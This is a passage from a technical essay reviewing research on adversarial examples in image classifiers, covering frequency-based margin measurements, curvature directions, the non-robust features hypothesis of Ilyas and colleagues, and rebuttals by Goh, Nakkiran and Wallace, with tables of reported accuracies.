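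Another experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues confirms that high frequencies in CIFAR-10 carry class information. They trained a network on a mixture of blurred images and images containing only the highest quarter of frequencies. It correctly classified 57.29% of the high-frequency test images, where guessing would give 10%. After 30 more epochs on blurred images alone, this accuracy fell to 10.01% and the boundaries at high frequencies disappeared, although those boundaries had not hurt the network's performance on blurred images. Another 30 epochs on the mixture raised the accuracy to 59.11%. The researchers infer that a boundary lasts only as long as training includes the features that maintain it.

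However, a direction with a large margin can still be informative. Ordinary MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, yet networks trained on digits without the lowest 14 by 14 of their 28 by 28 frequencies correctly classified about 98.7% of test digits filtered the same way. Ordinary training on MNIST therefore ignores much information that would have been enough to identify the digit.

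#### The choice of directions

All these profiles depend on the choice of wave patterns. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced them with random directions, the margins were nearly the same in every subspace, because each random subspace overlaps slightly with all the directions the network reacts to. Frequencies separate sensitive from insensitive directions much better, but each block may still mix informative and uninformative ones. A small margin at low frequencies therefore shows that the network reacts to something there, but not that every direction it reacts to is informative.

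Measuring small blocks separately can also miss sensitivity that is spread thinly across many of them, as the artificial data showed. An ImageNet picture has 224 by 224 frequencies in each colour, which makes 784 blocks of 8 by 8. If a linear classifier had the same margin in every block, its margin over all of them together would be √784, or 28, times smaller. If each high-frequency block instead had a margin ten times that of the lowest block, an attacker who combined more than a hundred of them would need a smaller change than an attacker confined to the lowest block. Measuring the margin over all high frequencies at once would test for this possibility, which separate block margins cannot rule out.

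### Two informative directions, only one of them used

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a second artificial dataset in which either of two directions alone can separate the classes. Along u₁, the classes lie at +ε and −ε as before, but now ε is small. Along u₂, the samples form twelve clusters spaced 10 units apart, and neighbouring clusters belong to opposite classes. The other 98 directions are noise. A network can separate the classes with one straight cut across u₁ or with eleven cuts across u₂.

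When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern along u₂ and was almost invariant along u₁. When ε rose above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single cut across u₁. A shift of a few tenths of a unit, in a dataset more than 100 units long, thus changed which direction the network was almost invariant along. Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch, and different random seeds gave the same result.

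The switch also made the network more fragile. Boundaries halfway between the clumps would lie 5 units from the samples. When ε is just over 0.5, a boundary across u₁ lies at most about half a unit away, so the halfway boundaries would have at least roughly ten times the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends toward solutions in which a straight path connects any two samples of the same class without leaving that class's region. They acknowledge that other tendencies could produce the same switch.

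### Invariance from adversarial training

They see the same sensitivity to the position of training samples in adversarial training, which moves each image only slightly. They measured the margins of adversarially trained networks, with training perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. Margins grew at all frequencies, as expected, but most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, the normally trained network's margin at high frequencies was already much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training.

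Throughout adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations' energy was concentrated at low frequencies, with almost none at high frequencies. The network thus became most invariant in directions that its training had barely perturbed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this to the second artificial dataset, where a small shift along u₁ changed the margin along u₂, and describe the effect as invariance in orthogonal directions. Modas presents the same measurements in his thesis but omits the word "orthogonal" from the claim.

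This could also happen in a less surprising way. Since the attacks are new for every batch, they could move to faint high-frequency patterns as soon as the network began to rely on them. The network might then stop using these patterns without the attacks ever putting much energy into them. The perturbations recorded during training are not enough to distinguish this from the explanation that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prefer.

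On either explanation, the network has stopped using information that helped it classify images. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 82.90% after adversarial training, compared with 93.03% for the same design after normal training. The added invariance at high frequencies covers directions that separate the classes, so it does not bring the network closer to the ideal of ignoring only irrelevant information.

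*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found a matching difference by adding the frequencies of adversarial examples step by step. The middle and high frequencies contributed most to the attack's effect on normally trained networks, while the low and middle frequencies contributed most for adversarially trained ones. But ignoring fine detail is not enough to make a network robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compared two networks biased towards low frequencies with seven "neurally guided" ones, whose training draws on brain data. The biased networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the guided ones, but their robustness improved only modestly.

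In a final experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked how many samples must move before invariance appears. They took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, chose 100 training images at random and replaced each with its own adversarial example, keeping the correct label. After further training, the accuracy was still 90%, but the boundary had moved much further from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. It had changed far less near 1,000 unmodified images. Moving a few samples is therefore enough to reshape the boundary near them. The experiment doesn't explain how adversarial training protects images the network has never seen, because the effect hardly spread.

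### Accuracy and vulnerability in the same directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, derived directions from the trained network, rather than choosing them in advance, by measuring how its decision boundary curves. Moving an image in a direction where the boundary runs flat alongside it never crosses the boundary, but a long enough step will cross if the boundary bends towards the image. For each class, they took the images that a network assigned to other classes, moved each one to the boundary with DeepFool, and measured the curvature there in every direction. They then averaged over the images to rank the directions from most curved to flattest.

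Moving images along a strongly curved direction switched them into or out of a particular class. Adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made one network trained on CIFAR-10 classify a picture of a deer as a frog, and the same pattern pushed other pictures towards "frog" almost regardless of what they showed. Subtracting the pattern often had a similar effect. Moving along another direction made the network classify frogs as other classes. Moving along the flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range, which is direct evidence of approximate invariance.

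Jetley and colleagues then tested which directions the networks need for classification. They kept only the test images' components along a chosen set of directions and measured the networks' accuracy. In many cases, a relatively small number of strongly curved directions was enough to determine the networks' decisions, while the same number of flat directions gave far lower accuracy. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks also lay mostly within the strongly curved set. When they confined the DeepFool attack to various subspaces, small perturbations succeeded only in the subspaces that the network used to classify ordinary images.

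If so, discarding vulnerable directions should reduce accuracy and still leave a network open to attack. To test this, the group removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet pictures by shrinking them from 227 pixels a side and enlarging them again, then gave them to AlexNet.

| Size after shrinking | Accuracy | Answers changed by the original perturbation | Answers changed by the perturbation enlarged ten times |
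|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking is a weak defence against larger perturbations. It cut the success rate of the original ones by more than half, but those were tiny, with an average ℓ2 size of about 0.24% of the image's own. Enlarging what was left of them tenfold restored most of their effect, and even then they measured only about 1.5% to 2% of the image. Shrinking to 100 pixels also lowered accuracy by almost ten points. An attacker who knew about the shrinking could design perturbations for it instead of enlarging the old ones.

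These results count against step 2 of the argument, that adversarial perturbations move images along non-discriminative directions. Along the most strongly curved directions, Jetley and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on training images as on test images, and a gap opened only once they added less curved ones. The vulnerable directions as a group therefore carry information that holds for new images, rather than just quirks of the training images, so they are discriminative in the data as well as important to the network. Jetley and colleagues conclude that accuracy and vulnerability come from the same simple responses to the same directions.

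However, their evidence concerns sets of directions, and a set can be informative even if some directions in it are not. For example, if the classes in a plane differ only in horizontal position, the plane separates them perfectly, but moving vertically provides no information about the class. Similarly, a perturbation confined to the vulnerable set could combine its directions in a way that carries no class information. Ruling this out would require testing whether the perturbations themselves predict the class.

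## Non-robust features: small patterns that predict the class

Jetley and colleagues showed that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to classify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, go further and argue that adversarial perturbations can consist of patterns that predict the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so if a faint texture separates cats from dogs as well as a tail or a pair of ears does, the network will use the texture too. An attacker can then change the network's answer by changing the texture. On this view, step 2 of the argument against invariance is false. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on different samples of the same data would find many of the same patterns.

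### Useful, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It might measure how furry the image looks, or just the brightness of one pixel. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over labelled images. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

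E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero, but an attacker can push that value below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since any useful feature lowers the loss.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the attacker can achieve. If f(x) = a·x/s, where a is a list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, then

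usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖\*/s.

The term ‖a‖\* is the largest change in a·x that an attacker can cause with a perturbation of size 1. For an ℓ2 limit it is the length of a, and for an ℓ∞ limit it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A linear feature is therefore fragile if an attacker can shift it by a large amount relative to its natural variation.

### Thousands of weak signals

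A feature can be highly predictive but fragile if it adds up many weak signals, as a linear classifier does when it sums tiny differences over thousands of pixel values. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a model of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Summing the weak coordinates predicts the label with over 99% accuracy if η is at least 3/√d, which is about 0.054 for a CIFAR-10 picture, where d = 3,072.

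Guessing the label from the sign of a single weak coordinate is correct 52.2% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 coordinates leaves the mean at 0.054 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every weak coordinate by 2η, or 0.108, towards the other class moves the average from +0.054 to −0.054, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to 0.13%. The shift in each coordinate is only about a tenth of the noise.

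| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Usefulness after a shift of 0.108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak coordinate | 52.2% | 0.054 | −0.054 |
| Average of the 3,072 weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.949 | −0.949 |
| The strong coordinate | 95% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The weak coordinates' joint direction separates the classes better than the strong coordinate does, even though each weak coordinate is nearly uninformative alone. In a test on 1,000 samples, an accuracy of 52.2% would be hard to tell from chance, so a researcher who checked the coordinates one at a time might well dismiss most of them as non-discriminative.

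Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this data can be both very accurate and robust to such shifts. The attack leaves most inputs with a correct strong coordinate and weak coordinates typical of the other class. Unattacked inputs from that other class look exactly the same when their strong coordinate is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong coordinate make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must classify at least four fifths of these correctly. It does so by following the weak coordinates. It then follows them on the attacked inputs too, where they indicate the wrong class, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More data wouldn't help, because the proof applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

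Adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss, changes which coordinates a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for a standard type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both, which is the accuracy of the strong coordinate alone. The robust classifier no longer uses thousands of coordinates that all carry class information.

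Some evidence suggests that real images contain such weak signals. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Goh looked for features that were both useful and fragile in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. No single principal direction of the data was both, because the fragile directions were not very useful on their own. But adding up all the fragile directions, each with the sign that fits the labels, produced a feature that was both useful and fragile.

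Researchers dispute whether photographs also force a choice between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that real image datasets are separated, with images of different classes lying well apart, and proves that a classifier whose output changes slowly near the images could then be both accurate and robust. On this account, adversarial training lowers accuracy because of the limits of current methods. But samples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues are separated too. Two samples from opposite classes are typically about 79 apart in ℓ2, and the attack has a size of only 6. Gaps between the images in a dataset therefore don't prove that any training method could find a classifier that is accurate and robust on new images. Ilyas and colleagues don't think the conflict is inevitable. In their example, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier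 exists, but ordinary training learns a fragile one because a fragile feature is also predictive.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues used a second model to find the source of the vulnerability. In it, the two classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It weights each direction by the distance between the classes divided by the variance, so even a small difference between the classes can get a large weight where the data vary little.

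This classifier uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in standard deviations of the data. The attacker is limited in ℓ2 distance, which counts a change of 0.1 the same in every direction. A direction in which the data hardly vary is easy to attack, because a step that is tiny in ℓ2 is large in Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues proved that an attacker who is penalized for larger perturbations does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions, which makes the two distances proportional.

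Two classes might have a standard deviation of 1 in a wide direction and 0.1 in a narrow one, with centres at ±2 and ±0.2 in those directions. Both directions are then equally informative, since each centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint along each. The best classifier is 99.8% accurate and gives the narrow direction ten times the weight of the wide one. Its boundary is only 0.40 from each class centre in ℓ2 distance, but 2.83 standard deviations away when each direction is scaled by its own standard deviation.

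Adversarial training leaves the estimated class centres where they are but inflates the estimated variances. For small attack budgets, and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues showed that a direction with true variance v gets the variance

v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance in the wide direction rises from 1 to 1.19, and in the narrow direction from 0.01 to 0.137, almost fourteen times its true value. The classifier now behaves as if the narrow direction were much noisier than it is. Accuracy drops to 98.5%, and the boundary moves out to 1.64 from each centre.

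The angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class centres also falls from 79 degrees to 35. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this result and offered it as an explanation of why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

Both directions in this example are discriminative, and the classifier is fragile because people limited the size of the attacker's changes in ℓ2 distance. If the limit used a metric defined by the data instead, no direction would be easier to attack than the data make it.

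### Taking features out of a dataset

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features in the data, then removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the activations in the layer from which that network computes its class scores. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, whatever its class, and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make

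‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

as small as possible, where x′ is the image being changed. They gave the result the label of x. The features that the robust network uses should then have about the same values in x′ as in x. All other features should keep the values they had in the random starting image, which have nothing to do with the label.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on these "robustified" images without attacks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a normally trained network.

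| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robustified images started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

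The robustified images gave considerable robustness without adversarial training, and the control shows that the procedure alone doesn't produce that robustness. The control images tend to look like the random starting picture, not like the class on their label, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

The network is much less robust than one trained adversarially. At the 0.25 limit, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the loss to what the network learned not fully carrying over from the training images to new ones, or from robustified images to ordinary ones.

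Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design, which rules out the objection that the new images literally copy the robust network's parameters into the new one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they answer a similar objection to a related experiment by saying that passing on features from one network to another is "precisely our hypothesis too".

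Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the robustness is real. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a network trained on robustified images kept 12.37% accuracy. This test is harder than the original, which used an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, because a perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 size of up to 0.87. At the original limit, they measured 18.93% under AutoAttack, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The published figures were therefore roughly right, but the robustness falls quickly as the perturbations get larger.

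Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found the same decline. Their network trained on robustified images had 42.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 3/255 and 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Li and colleagues take the gap as a sign that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues attribute it to the filter. When they used their new network to build another dataset, the images resembled those from a normally trained network, which suggests that the new network still relied on non-robust features. They argue that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a dataset cannot contain robust features without also containing non-robust ones.

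If this is right, the experiment never isolated robust features, so its modest robustness counts less against the theory, but the experiment also provides less support for it. Engstrom and colleagues present the robustified dataset as a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient of training makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset. Networks trained on it have almost no robustness at 8/255, which weakens the counterexample. Engstrom and colleagues also say that they never meant to attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset, or to deny that some are "bugs" of a particular network.

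#### Are the features useful without labels?

Li and colleagues also doubt that non-robust features are useful in general, and conclude that they are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They trained networks on robustified and control images with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

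This doesn't make the features non-discriminative. A method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The way the images were made also makes non-robust features harder to learn here. A control image mostly shows its random starting picture, which is unrelated to the label, so a network trained without labels will mostly learn about that picture.

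### What these features do on ordinary images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary with adversarial training on five datasets of small medical images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on all five by 2 to 12 percentage points, including a drop from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides. That loss alone doesn't prove that non-robust features were useful, because adversarial training is also harder to do well. But networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial images also scored well above chance on every dataset.

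When Mouton and colleagues corrupted the test images with distortions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast, the adversarially trained network overtook the ordinary one on four of the five datasets. On retinal scans, the ordinary network was 27.72% accurate and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. They used only artificial corruptions and didn't train any network to withstand them, so the gap might be smaller in practice. Still, a feature that predicts the class in one set of images can fail badly in a slightly different set.

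Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered images. Of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, only a normally trained network classified 5,002 correctly, and only an adversarially trained one classified another 2,140 correctly. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 pictures let the normal network classify 31.8% of them correctly. I don't find this very convincing. Any two networks disagree on some pictures, and the normal network's accuracy on these 2,140 was zero by selection, so almost any change to them could only raise it. Cropping the edges slightly removed about a third of the pictures from the group and added about as many others, as one would expect if many were close calls. A useful feature only has to be right on average, and the counts of 5,002 and 2,140 fit a network whose non-robust features help more often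 than they hurt.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the average output of four others, trained identically from different random starts, also changed. With perturbations of at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks barely affected the other four networks, and Crawford and colleagues regard these as bugs of the attacked network. At 8/255, the usual limit, the share was 0.2%. The measure assumes that whatever fools all five networks is a feature of the data, although networks of the same design might also share flaws. If the assumption holds, non-robust features seem to account for most adversarial examples at 8/255, but not at 1/255.

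### Who decides which features should matter

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". If non-robust features really predict the class, the data cannot determine whether a classifier should ignore them, because that depends on which perturbations people want it to withstand. People who want it to ignore these features want invariance to some discriminative directions, and a network without that invariance is responding to relevant variation. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people must build their own preferences into training to get robust networks. They add that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

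Which predictive patterns a classifier should use depends on where it will be used. A hospital that always uses the same scanner may reasonably want every predictive pattern, while one that expects its equipment to change has good reason to give some up. Once people have decided where the classifier will be used, whether a feature predicts the class there is a question of fact.

All of this assumes that the non-robust features in real networks resemble the average of weak signals in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Goh pointed out that the formal definition also covers mixtures of a robust feature and noise. For example, a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 could be added to 20 times a pure noise coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mixture would still have a usefulness of 0.88, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could reduce its usefulness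 to −0.10, mainly by changing the noise coordinate. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust. A network that relied on it would be reacting to a direction that carries no class information, as step 2 describes. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, and rely on training with mislabelled adversarial images to rule them out.

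## What networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images

An attack might change a pattern that predicts the class or noise that the network happens to react to. Goh's mixtures of the two meet the formal definition of a non-robust feature, so we can't use the definition to tell which one real attacks change. Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to find out. If perturbations contain predictive patterns, a new network should be able to learn the classes from them, even when the training labels contradict everything a person can see in the images.

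### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on correctly labelled images. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to alter the image so that the network would assign it to that class. On CIFAR-10, the change had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a bird perturbed towards "cat" was labelled "cat" but still looked like a bird. Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

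The experiment used two kinds of target labels. Random targets were drawn from all classes with equal probability, so the label had nothing to do with what the image showed. Fixed targets were always the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". Both kinds were also tested on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect, with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation limited to 3.

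| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes are dogs. If all 203 are equally common in the test set, always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. But neither labelling method favours that answer, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and fixed targets give the dog pictures a different label.

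Fixed targets are a stricter test than random ones. With random targets, the visible content of an image doesn't predict its label, so a network has little to learn from except the perturbation. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly but gives the wrong label for every test image. A network that learned from the visible content would, for example, label every bird a cat, and its test accuracy would be zero. To score above chance, the network has to rely on the perturbations even though it could fit the training labels using the visible content.

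Ilyas and colleagues checked how far the network had also learned the obvious rule, which was to give each image the shifted class ("cat" for a bird). On CIFAR-10, its predictions matched the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. A robust network hardly uses non-robust features, so attacking it doesn't add them to the images, and the new network learned the visible content. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

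The fixed-target result also addresses Goh's mixtures. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on such a mixture would change only its noise part. The predictive part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to associate that part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

### Robust features that leak in

Even a small perturbation can slightly change a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature with the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. The attack then shifts the feature in every image by 0.1 towards its label, which creates a weak link, and a network that magnifies this link will classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly. This cannot happen if every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog". A perturbed dog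 then has the value −0.9, which still indicates a dog, so a network that uses the feature learns to associate dog values with the label "cat", and cat values with "dog".

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each class, because the robustness of linear features can be calculated exactly. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on the perturbed images, using only these ten features. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training with random targets and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training with fixed targets.

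Leakage therefore explains part of the random-target result. The matching accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and so understates the share that leakage could explain. That share may be larger still, because a nonlinear classifier could extract more from robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues ran a control with random targets and perturbations from an adversarially trained network, accuracy was 25.2%, close to Goh's 23.5%.

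Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point and replied that leakage was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets. Goh found no leakage with fixed targets and considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the 43.7% accuracy. That result is therefore much better evidence for the feature view than the 63.3% accuracy with random targets.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

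Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing anything another network could use. An ordinary attack lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x′, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where f is the attacked network, x′ the altered image, t the target class and y the true class. The fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. The sum is small only if f answers t while the other ten still answer y.

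Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit was 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Network trained on the images: matches true class | Matches shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
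| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on the mislabelled, perturbed images learned the visible content and scored far below chance on the true labels. Nakkiran concludes that these examples are just bugs of the attacked network, and that whether an adversarial example is a feature or a bug depends on how the attacker finds it.

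The low scores rule out a usable amount of information about the target class, but these perturbations may still contain other features. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the original class, so the attack may add faint features of that class. With fixed targets, those features would push a new network further towards the shifted labels.

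Engstrom and colleagues agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs, but replied that fixing these will not remove a network's vulnerability as long as other examples come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on fixed-target images made against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend because they do not transfer to other networks, and networks do not learn useful features from them.

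Another part of the reply is less secure. Nakkiran suggested that an ordinary attack might add some real features along with a random component. An attack that pushes a dog picture towards "airplane", for instance, might make it slightly bluer. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if only a little of the real features leaked in, a new network would still mostly follow the visible content, whereas theirs followed the perturbations more often, by 43.7% to 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's own run of the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the network followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Which signal a network follows more often evidently depends on details such as the attack and the network design. Even so, 23.7% is more than twice the rate expected from guessing, even though the visible content favoured a different answer.

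#### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, either all black (every value −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image perfectly and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per value was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image.

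The network was robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile later, as it fitted the wrong labels. Fitting them requires its output to change abruptly between a mislabelled square and its correctly labelled neighbours. The noise in a square is independent of its label, so a change that stays within the noise range carries no information about the class. For this network, both step 2 of the argument against invariance (that adversarial perturbations move images along non-discriminative directions) and the argument's conclusion are true.

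### Copying the first network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. The network then labelled all 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those images with these wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set.

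Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its outputs. The wrong labels contain information about how the first network responds to images. Wallace also used a network trained on MNIST digits to label FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels correctly classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits. Wallace concludes that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another network's errors, which can work without adversarial perturbations.

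Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network copies the features the first one uses, and becomes accurate only if those features are useful. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog. A new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Nakkiran's images are also a problem for the distillation account. Their labels match the attacked network's answers as closely as the labels in the original experiment did, yet the networks trained on them did not come to resemble the attacked network.

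Another of Wallace's examples shows that a network can copy what another has memorised without learning any predictive feature. Wallace gave 32 random points in a plane random labels, trained a small network until it had memorised them all, and then trained a second network on adversarial examples against the first. The second network assigned 23 of the 32 original points their original labels, where guessing would give about 16. Because the labels were random, no feature of the data could predict them, so the second network had recovered part of what the first had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, tested on images that neither network had seen, where copying the accidental patterns the first network had memorised would not help.

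*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that also does without useful features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin surface, and the decision boundary runs close to it, just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. An attack pushes each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. A new network trained only on the displaced images, with their target labels, then learns a boundary that leaves the original cat images on the "cat" side. Up and down carry no class information in this model, because all natural images lie on the surface. However, Nakkiran's perturbations also push images across the attacked network's boundary, yet networks trained on them learn the shifted labels instead, a difference that the simple version of the model doesn't explain.

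### Networks trained without labels

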